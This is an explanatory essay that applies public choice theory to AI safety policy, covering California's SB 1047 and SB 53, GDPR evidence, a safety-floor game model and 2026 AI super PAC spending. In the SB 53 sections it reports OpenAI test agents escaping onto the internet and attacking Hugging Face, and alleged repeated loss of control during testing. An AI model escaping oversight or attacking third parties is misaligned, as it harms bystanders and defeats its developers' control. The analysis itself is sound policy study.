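# Public choice theory and AI safety strategy: which safety proposals work when firms, agencies and legislators are self-interested

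## Public choice theory and the interests at stake in AI safety

Public choice theory is the study of politics on the assumption that voters, legislators, officials and firms pursue their own interests. Economists developed it from the late 1950s by applying their methods for studying markets to elections, legislatures and government agencies. They have since used it to study tariffs, trucking, banking, drug approval and pollution control.

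AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. Much of it now depends on politics. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would have to accept rules, inspections, lawsuits or delays that cost them money, and legislators and officials would have to impose and enforce them. A technically sound proposal can still fail because someone whose help it needs has a reason not to cooperate. Public choice theory is a way to look for such people and organizations in advance.

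### The same person in the market and in politics

In chapter 3 of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended the basic premise of public choice theory by arguing that the same people take part in markets and politics and, on the whole, bring the same values to both. Most political theorists had assumed that citizens seek the common good when they take part in public decisions. Hardly anyone had examined why a person who haggles over the price of a house should "shift his psychological and moral gears" before voting on housing.

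Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan later added a methodological argument for assuming the same motives in markets and politics, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. If an economist models shoppers as selfish and voters as public-spirited, and then concludes that government provides some service better than the market does, the economist can't tell whether the result comes from the institution or from the switch in assumptions.

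Much of the hostility to public choice comes from reading more into the premise of self-interest than Buchanan and Tullock put there. They did not claim that everyone is corrupt or cares only for money. Their example, borrowed from the economist Philip Wicksteed, is Paul the tent-maker, who may work for love of God, for his church, for his friends or for himself. The theory of markets holds in every case, so long as he leaves his customers' interests out of the bargain. Buchanan and Tullock expected the assumption to explain politics less well than markets, and thought it could explain "only some undetermined fraction of collective action".

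Their chapter contains a broad and a narrow version of the assumption. In the broad version, people want different things and pursue them, which is as true of a campaigner who gives up a salary to prevent a disaster as it is of a lobbyist. Because this version fits almost any behavior, nobody can use it to predict what a legislature will do. In the narrow version, people on average prefer more measurable wealth to less. This leads to predictions, some of which turn out to be false. The narrow version, with officials' interest in votes and careers added, is therefore the one worth testing on AI companies and their regulators.

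In his chapter *The Threat of Leviathan*, Buchanan advises reformers to stop searching for evil men and look at "the institutions manned by ordinary people". By that reasoning, an AI executive's sincerity matters less than what an ordinary successor would do in the same job.

### Olson's condition and the silent majority

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that, contrary to common belief, self-interested people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it. Lower taxes and cleaner air are collective goods, meaning that whoever obtains them for a group cannot withhold them from members who did nothing. Each member therefore does best by free riding, which is enjoying the benefit without contributing to it. A collective action problem arises when all members reason this way and the group gets nothing, though every member would have gained from acting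 together.

Olson gave an exact condition for escaping it. Let *V* be the total gain to the group, *C* the cost of obtaining it, and *F* the fraction of *V* that goes to one member. That member gains *F* × *V*, and will pay the entire cost alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, or in his form:

*F* > *C* / *V*

If at least one member meets the condition, the group will probably get what it wants. If none does, the members need an agreement to share the cost, and a large group also needs either compulsion or a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed.

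Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $200 million and be worth $10 to each of 330 million people. The developers would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $3.3 billion, for a net gain of $2.3 billion. Suppose also that an effective campaign for or against the rule costs $20 million. For a developer, *V* is the $1 billion that the industry saves by blocking the rule, *F* is one fifth and *C*/*V* is one fiftieth. *F* is ten times *C*/*V*, so the condition holds, and any one of the five could pay for the whole campaign and still be $180 million ahead. For a citizen, *F* is one in 330 million and *C*/*V* is one in 165, so the condition fails. Split equally, the campaign would cost each citizen six cents for a return of $10, but no citizen has a selfish reason to contribute, because one person's six cents would not change whether the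 rule passes.

Olson called a group like the five developers "privileged" and a group like the 330 million "latent". If the campaign cost $300 million, the developers would become an "intermediate" group. No firm would pay for it alone, but five firms can monitor one another, and each would still gain by paying $60 million if they could agree to split the cost. Unequal size makes action easier. If one developer stood to lose $600 million and the other four $100 million each, the largest would pay the full $300 million and the others would benefit without paying, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

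Even groups that act tend to do too little. Each member stops spending when another dollar would bring that member less than a dollar of gain, so a developer with a fifth of the stake stops when another dollar of lobbying would still save the industry nearly five. By this logic, industry underspends on lobbying too, though it spends far more than the public does.

This is too strong as a description of people. Ostrom notes that it came to be known as the "zero contribution thesis", but people do contribute to charities and protest movements, and in laboratory games many strangers put money into a common pool, at least in the early rounds. Olson himself wrote in a footnote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for philanthropic and religious organisations. That exception is large in AI safety, where donors with no financial stake in the outcome pay for much of the research and advocacy.

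Voting raises the same difficulty. A citizen could spend an evening finding out which candidate backs the safety rule, but a single vote almost never decides an election. If the chance is one in ten million and the rule is worth $10 to a selfish citizen, the evening's research is worth one ten-thousandth of a cent to him, so it is sensible to stay uninformed. Economists call this rational ignorance. Even a selfish voter who was certain that the rule would save his life, and who valued his life at $10 million, would expect to gain only $1 from the research.

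A voter who cares about strangers has much more reason to study the issue. A ten-millionth of the country's $2.3 billion is $230, enough to justify an evening's reading. Elections bundle hundreds of issues together, so the true figure is lower for both voters, but the gap between them remains. Rational ignorance results from selfishness as much as from long odds, so campaigners who want voters to study AI policy probably do better to appeal to their concern for other people.

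### Why an industry might ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works to its benefit, though he noted exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Industries seek regulation because the state can compel people, a power no company has. Cash subsidies attract new firms that take a share, whereas a legal barrier to entry protects existing firms. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

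Stigler argues that voters tolerate this because political decisions differ from purchases. In the market's choice between trains and planes, a person who never travels takes no part, while a big shipper takes part daily. In politics, everyone votes on everything, including hundreds of matters that barely affect them. When a policy helps one group a great deal and harms each outsider only a little, learning about it isn't worth the outsiders' time.

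Stigler's statistical evidence was less convincing than his prose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler found stricter weight limits in states where railway hauls were short, and looser ones where farms had many trucks. He also found looser limits where roads were good, a measure he had included to represent the public's concern about damage to highways. Together the three factors accounted for half the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. By his own figures, then, the railways, farmers and the public all influenced the limits. A second test, on when states began to license barbers, nurses and other occupations, gave results that he admitted were "not robust".

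Later readers have questioned the claim. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists as the article's first weakness that Stigler "overclaims". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, observe that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though nearly everyone now credits him with the idea. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer a law or agency away from the public interest and towards its own. A law that companies like therefore counts as captured only if they steered it away from the public interest.

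Sam Peltzman proposed the best-known revision of Stigler's theory in 1976. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, the original theory could not explain why regulators made electric utilities charge the same rate to a customer next door to the grid and to one 500 miles away, which had no evident benefit for producers. In Peltzman's model, a politician wants votes and can get them from both the industry and consumers. A higher regulated price raises profits and wins the industry's support, but it also angers consumers. The politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as many votes as it gained, which leaves it between the competitive price and the monopoly price. A scandal that makes voters angrier pushes the price down.

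Peltzman also accepts that a rule can protect the public and shield big firms at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the paperwork of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market. Stigler noted, however, that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

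The most quoted phrase in this literature comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Yandle wrote in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had joined the government to teach officials some economics, but found that many already knew plenty and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in abolishing the costly rules they lived under. He explained this with the example of a coalition between Baptists, who support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who support the same laws because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. The phrase has since meant any alliance in which one group wants a rule for moral reasons and another profits from it. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "crude", which is fair, since it gives no way to judge whether a given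 rule is good.

A safety rule can be worth having even when bootleggers support it, as the invented example shows. Suppose the rule costs a firm of any size the same $200 million, and that this keeps a sixth developer out of the market. With less competition, each of the five existing developers raises its profits by $250 million. Each now gains $50 million from a rule it would otherwise have fought, and would spend up to that much to get it passed. Such spending is rent-seeking, the use of resources to gain income through political favour instead of production. The public pays the extra $1.25 billion in higher prices, just under $4 a head, but still keeps more than $6 of its $10-a-head safety benefit. If the benefit were only $3 a head, the same coalition would leave the public worse off. Spotting the bootleggers is easier than telling these cases apart, which requires estimating both the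 safety benefit and the damage to competition.

### Where AI safety falls on Wilson's grid

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted all these cases by whether a policy's costs are concentrated or diffuse, and whether its benefits are. Actors organise when stakes are concentrated, meaning large for a few, but mostly do not when stakes are diffuse, meaning small for each of many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book in which Wilson set out the scheme, gives his names for the four combinations. The examples in the table come from a Stanford University teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

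| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing loopholes |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: rivers and harbours | Majoritarian politics: welfare increases |

Most AI safety rules belong at the top right, because a few developers bear the cost and everybody shares the benefit, a lower chance of disaster. This benefit reaches more people than that of most regulation, including people abroad and people not yet born, who have no vote in the country that makes the rule. If the invented rule were worth $10 to each of eight billion people, the total would be $80 billion, but Peltzman's vote-counting politician would consider only the 4 per cent or so that went to American voters. A big country may still find the rule worthwhile, as the United States would here, with $3.3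 billion gained for $1 billion spent, but a small country with one large developer might not.

Clean air is the closest earlier case. The political scientist R. Shep Melnick describes people who want to breathe it as a classic large, disorganised group, facing a few companies that bear most of the cost. Congress still passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which a reader of Olson would not have expected. Wilson called this kind of politics "entrepreneurial" because he thought it depended on an entrepreneur, who may be a senator, a campaigner or a journalist, taking up the cause and rousing the public for long enough to get a law through, often after a disaster or a scandal. He was dismissive of capture as a general theory. DeLong quotes him as writing that a single explanation of regulatory politics is "about as helpful as" a single explanation of disease. Wilson also gave much weight to ideas,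 including those that officials had picked up in college.

A safety rule can still be repealed after it passes. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes Wilson's scheme as a classification of policy *changes*, and repealing a rule is a different type of change from passing it. Repeal concentrates benefits on the developers and spreads the burden across everyone else. This is client politics, in which industries usually do well, and the public may have stopped paying attention by the time repeal is proposed.

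Some critics of AI regulation would put the original rules in the client cell too. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that poorly designed restrictions on technology have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, so companies like Google and Facebook will end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to the general law of torts, contracts and crime. His argument is compatible with the clean-air comparison because the two concern different rules. A duty that falls only on the largest developers belongs in the top-right cell, but a licence that every newcomer must buy may belong in the client cell at the bottom left.

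The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites in a footnote, raises a harder objection by asking what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This is often the case with AI, where expert estimates of the danger differ by orders of magnitude and a company cannot be sure whether a rule will cripple it or its rivals. Actors who cannot work out their interests must rely on other things, such as ideology, trust in a source or the advice of their staff. Predicting behavior from interests is therefore most justified for near-term, measurable costs, such as a fine or a delayed product launch, and least justified for the catastrophe itself.

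### Five questions for a safety proposal

Public choice writers often ask whether a proposal is incentive-compatible. The formal sense of the term goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in the early 1970s. A set of rules is incentive-compatible if no participant can gain by departing from it, in particular by misreporting something only they know. A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid is incentive-compatible because bidders can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. If a regulator asks developers how dangerous their models are and delays the dangerous ones, the rules are not incentive-compatible, because a developer can avoid the delay by understating the danger.

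In the looser sense, which suits laws and agreements better, a proposal is incentive-compatible when each actor whose cooperation it needs serves its own interests best by cooperating. Buchanan and Tullock made a moral case for this aim, arguing that restraining self-interest takes scarce effort, so institutions should require as little of it as possible. Their view allows that good people exist, but a sensible design relies on their goodwill only where no incentive applies.

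Five questions follow for any proposal.

1. Who gains and who loses, and how much each? The amount per head predicts behaviour better than the total does. The count has to include any profit from keeping rivals out, which can turn an opponent of the rule into a sponsor.

2. Who will organise? Few members and large stakes make it likely. So does an existing organisation, since, as Olson pointed out, a group that has already organised for some other purpose has met the cost of doing so. Donors and volunteers with no material stake are the likeliest source of surprises.

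3. Will each actor whose action the proposal needs take that action? A law needs a sponsor, a majority, a signature, an agency with staff, and companies that comply. Stigler thought it useless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways, and compared it to scolding a grocery chain for selling groceries. Reformers had to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than service to the carriers.

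4. Does anyone with a private stake detect and punish breaches? An injured customer can collect damages, an insurer wants to avoid paying claims, and an honest firm loses sales to a cheating one. Officials can enforce rules as well, but Yandle came to think that they keep down their own costs, such as blame for mistakes and trouble with legislators, before anyone else's.

5. Does the arrangement survive a change of officeholders or of market position? Yandle cites work by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, who found that the Federal Trade Commission's conduct followed the liberal or conservative make-up of the congressional committees overseeing it. He also recalls how AT&T's protected telephone monopoly lost its value to AT&T once microwave and satellite links had opened up better business that the same regulations barred it from entering. An AI developer that favours strict licensing while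 it leads the field may want something else after two bad years.

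## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: from a vetoed liability bill to a signed disclosure law

California tried twice in two years to regulate frontier AI developers. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Mostly the same companies had a stake in both bills, so the SB 1047 clauses missing from SB 53 are a fair guide to what those companies objected to most.

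### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have made developers answerable for what their models did. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sued for damages and a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a later violation.

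Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Meta, which let anyone download and modify its models, objected to being held responsible for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, xAI, also supported the bill. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* describes weeks of competing lobbying by technology firms, celebrities, billionaires and the workers who build AI. Some of those workers had already influenced the debate, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB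 1047* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier companies warned of risks as grave as human extinction.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill looked only at a model's size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that the time to deal with a dangerous system is while a company is building it, because nobody can enforce rules afterwards about how people use it or what it does on its own.

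Newsom also noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Those companies pay taxes, employ voters and fund campaigns, and could credibly threaten to grow elsewhere. Most of the people SB 1047 would have protected live outside California, and few Californians were following the bill. Many expected Newsom to run for president, and he had more to lose from signing the bill than from vetoing it, unless a disaster followed.

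The legislature's votes are harder to explain this way. Rich, organised companies fought the bill and lost by wide margins in both houses. This looks like Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, with Wiener as the entrepreneur. Some legislators may have seen little political risk in voting yes because they expected a veto, but that is a guess.

### What changed in a year

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of expert advisers led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report encouraged Wiener to go ahead, and within weeks he had added disclosure duties to SB 53. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in May, before it contained those duties, so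 the vote is weak evidence of support for the final law.

The table sets the vetoed text beside the signed one, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* page reproduces.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and some costly adaptations of them | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
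| **Central duty** | Take reasonable care; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments |
| **Outside auditor** | Compulsory every year | Optional; the developer discloses how far it used one |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have already hurt someone; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
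| **Largest civil penalty** | 10 to 30 per cent of the cost of training compute, for harmful breaches | $1 million per violation |
| **Special whistleblower protection** | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| **New regulator** | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 explains little of why he signed SB 53. He had complained that the first bill covered only the largest models, yet the law he signed keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold. The legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The two bills did differ in their cost to developers.

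SB 1047's auditors, liability for damages and legal ban on risky releases would have been expensive for any company, however careful. SB 53 required a safety framework, which added little expense for companies that already had one. According to the bill's findings, the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and its backers used this as a selling point. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, that called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

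The penalties shrank even more than the duties. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first harmful breach. SB 53's $1 million penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

SB 53 also offered benefits to several groups. Companies got a ban on new local rules about catastrophic AI risk, and the possibility of meeting a federal reporting standard instead of California's. The law also set up a fourteen-seat body to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster to be housed at the University of California if possible, and reserved three of the seats for labour organisations. The University of California and several unions supported the bill. They may well have cared about safety too, and the seats are unpaid, but a political scientist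 would expect a bill's supporters to include groups that benefit from it.

SB 53 still had opponents. The Senate analysts' list, dated 9 September 2025, includes eight business associations, among them TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, but no frontier developer under its own name. An association lets its members share both the cost of lobbying and the blame for it. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that disclosure would expose business secrets and that the paperwork would burden startups, though parts of its letter addressed an earlier draft. Anthropic endorsed the bill in the week of 9 September, while OpenAI opposed it.

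Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry still weakened the bill before it passed. His *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. An engineer outside the safety team who finds something alarming doesn't qualify for the new protections. She can still use California's general whistleblower statute, but that statute covers reports of lawbreaking, and much that is dangerous in AI is legal.

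The protection is strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Only this part of SB 53 gives anyone a private reason to go to court, and the amendments limited it to a small part of each company's staff.

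Newsom benefited from SB 53 because he could sign the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety without imposing much on the industry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that his signing statement offered the law as a blueprint for other states. By October 2026 New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The expert report is also part of the explanation, since Newsom had asked for evidence and then acted on it. But a report that recommended compulsory audits and damages would have put him in a much harder position.

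### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. A self-interested company therefore has an incentive to promise little or to be vague. The risk of public embarrassment counters this incentive, because the company must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Which of the two is stronger depends on enforcement.

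The first allegation came in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the law, accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety commitments when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The group answered that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and stick to it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second accusation by the group, made in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

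Both times, a small organisation with no money at stake raised the alarm. Olson's theory wouldn't predict that it would exist, and SB 53 gives it no power to sue, since only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Before the law passed, his department estimated that the work would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, and told legislators it would need new funding to cover the cost.

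SB 53 faced its hardest test in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack, and that Wiener now calls this a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its own developer counts only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 probably would have covered the attack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls,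 if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it relied on older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. A claim under unfair competition law can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of every incident. If that is right, the state's lawyers had to subpoena the most important facts despite SB 53's disclosure requirements.

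The first public summaries of incident and whistleblower reports under SB 53 are due from January 2027, as are the first recommendations on whether to change the law's thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

### Do safety rules serve the incumbents?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks laws like these will end up protecting the biggest AI companies. It casts safety advocates as Yandle's Baptists and the leading developers as his bootleggers. Competition gives the developers a motive to seek rules that small rivals would struggle to afford to follow. By R Street's account, five or six companies have taken turns leading the field, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. The incumbents are also better placed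 to influence the rules, because legislators depend on them for technical knowledge and they are already organised, while companies that don't exist yet have no lobbyists. Thomas Metcalf raised a similar concern in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025).

The logic is sound, but it requires a rule that burdens small firms, and SB 53 mostly doesn't. A startup that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the act. One that exceeds that threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents, respect whistleblower protections and publish a short document listing such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It faces no civil penalty under the act even if it fails to publish. If anything, the law raises incumbents' costs relative to their challengers'. A new venture that belongs to a large company is an exception,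 because the revenue test counts affiliates.

The companies' lobbying is also evidence against R Street's account. A firm that expects a law to keep out its rivals should lobby for it, but Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047. Support from Anthropic and Musk fits the account better, though both would have faced the bill's full duties and both had been warning about AI for years.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said it wanted the law "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). R Street's essay gives two motives for such a request, to burden competitors or to head off harsher rules. The second seems likelier here, since a scandal had just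 made harsher rules more probable. The details of any amendment would help show which motive applied. A duty to report accidents during testing would most burden companies that run enormous tests, including OpenAI, while a lower revenue threshold would burden its challengers.

Capture can also work by keeping rules weak, and the path from SB 1047 to SB 53 looks much more like this than like incumbents using regulation to keep out competitors. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, whose main worry was that industry influence would produce weak AI regulation or none. Fifteen cited agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and thirteen cited advocacy.

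R Street would rather leave the job to private bodies such as insurers and standard-setters, which lose business if their assurances prove worthless. That could work for risks to paying customers. But Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's tests went wrong and harmed it, and bystanders can't put pressure on a company by withdrawing their business.

### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

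Critics who expect safety rules to entrench big firms often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. They have real evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15 per cent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and relative concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third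 of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that the number of new apps entering it fell by half.

The GDPR is a weak comparison for SB 53, because it applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data and gives small firms only minor relief. SB 53 applies to a handful of companies, all large enough to train a frontier model. The GDPR is more like a rule on everyone who uses AI in medicine, hiring or lending. A hospital that had to vouch for its AI supplier would have good reason to pick a famous one, just as websites kept Google and dropped little-known vendors. The GDPR evidence is therefore more worrying for regulating AI according to where people use it, which Newsom seemed to prefer in his veto message, than for SB 1047.

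### When a weak safety rule makes AI less safe

A game-theoretic model gives another reason to be careful about regulating only the users. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a generalist, who builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular field, such as medicine. Each decides how much to invest in safety and in performance, and they share the revenue from the finished product. Before they start, a regulator may set a minimum safety level for the generalist's model, the finished product, or both.

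An invented example that leaves performance aside shows how the game works. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $20, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost in dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. With no regulation, each company adds 5 units, because a sixth would cost it $11 and earn it only $10. The product ends up with 10 units of safety, and each company receives $100, spends $25 and keeps $75.

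Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have at least 9 units and makes the specialist alone responsible for meeting that floor. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 9, so it can invest nothing and keep the full $90 it collects. The specialist adds all 9 units at a cost of $81 and is left with $9. The rule therefore lowers safety from 10 units, which the market already delivered, to 9. In this example, any floor between 7.5 and 10 units has the same effect. A lower floor changes nothing, because the generalist does better by investing as before.

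| Safety floor | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist keeps | Specialist keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75 | $75 |
| Finished product: 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | $90 | $9 |
| Generalist's model: 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 | $66 | $105 |
| Generalist's model: 10; finished product: 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $100 | $100 |

The bottom row may be the most surprising, because both companies earn more under strict rules than under none. They could have chosen 10 units each without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to do it. If the generalist had gone up to 10 on its own, the specialist would still have added only 5, and the generalist would have kept $50 instead of $75. Floors on both companies prevent free-riding, so each would want the other to be bound by the rule.

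Laufer and colleagues prove that every game with quadratic costs of this kind has safety floors that backfire, provided the players would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A floor can backfire only if it is no higher than the safety level the market would reach anyway. Badly placed floors can also backfire when the regulator sets them for both players, but a floor never backfires when it applies to the generalist alone.

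SB 1047 and SB 53 both put their main duties on the generalist, which is the safer place for them in this model. But SB 53 hardly counts as a floor, because each developer writes its own standard, and the model assumes penalties strict enough to make companies comply. The mutual gains also depend on customers paying for safety. If customers pay only for performance, or if the harm falls on third parties, as it did at Hugging Face, a floor can still be worth having, but companies will see it as a cost and oppose it. Most large developers fought SB 1047, which suggests that they expected no mutual gains from it or did not trust the state to hold their rivals to the same rule.

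## The New York primary of 2026 and the AI super PACs

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote a law on frontier AI and then ran for Congress. A group funded by AI investors and executives, including some of the industry's richest backers, spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and a rival group tied to Anthropic spent even more to help him. He lost the primary in June 2026. The campaign against him targeted a bill's author, whereas in California the companies had tried to influence the bills and the governor who would sign them.

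### What a vote-seeking legislator weighs

A legislator who wants to keep her seat needs campaign money, and she has to guess which issues voters will remember on polling day. An AI safety bill doesn't help her much with donors or voters. Few people have a financial reason to donate to its sponsor, and if the law works, nobody notices the disaster it prevented.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief. It gained nothing detectable from spending on preparedness, although the study estimates that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 of later damage. The study covers only presidents and natural disasters, and the counties it compares may differ in other ways. But voters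 seem even less likely to reward efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, because they have seen floods but never an AI catastrophe.

A super PAC can turn this weak reward into a loss. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Suppose, as an invented example, that sponsoring a safety bill raises a legislator's chance of winning her next election by one percentage point, and that an attack by a super PAC lowers it by ten. She will sponsor the bill only if she thinks the chance of an attack is below one in ten. A super PAC with $100 million that spends $8 million on each attack can afford twelve. If 30 legislators sponsor safety bills, each faces a 40 per cent chance of attack, which is too high for sponsoring to help them. The chance falls below one in ten only if more than 120 legislators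 sponsor bills.

Legislators therefore have a collective action problem of their own, because each would be safe if enough others sponsored the bill, but nobody wants to be among the first. The attackers only have to keep the number of sponsors low, and a single famous defeat might do that. If a rival super PAC supports the sponsors and halves the damage from an attack, 60 sponsors are enough to make each of them safe.

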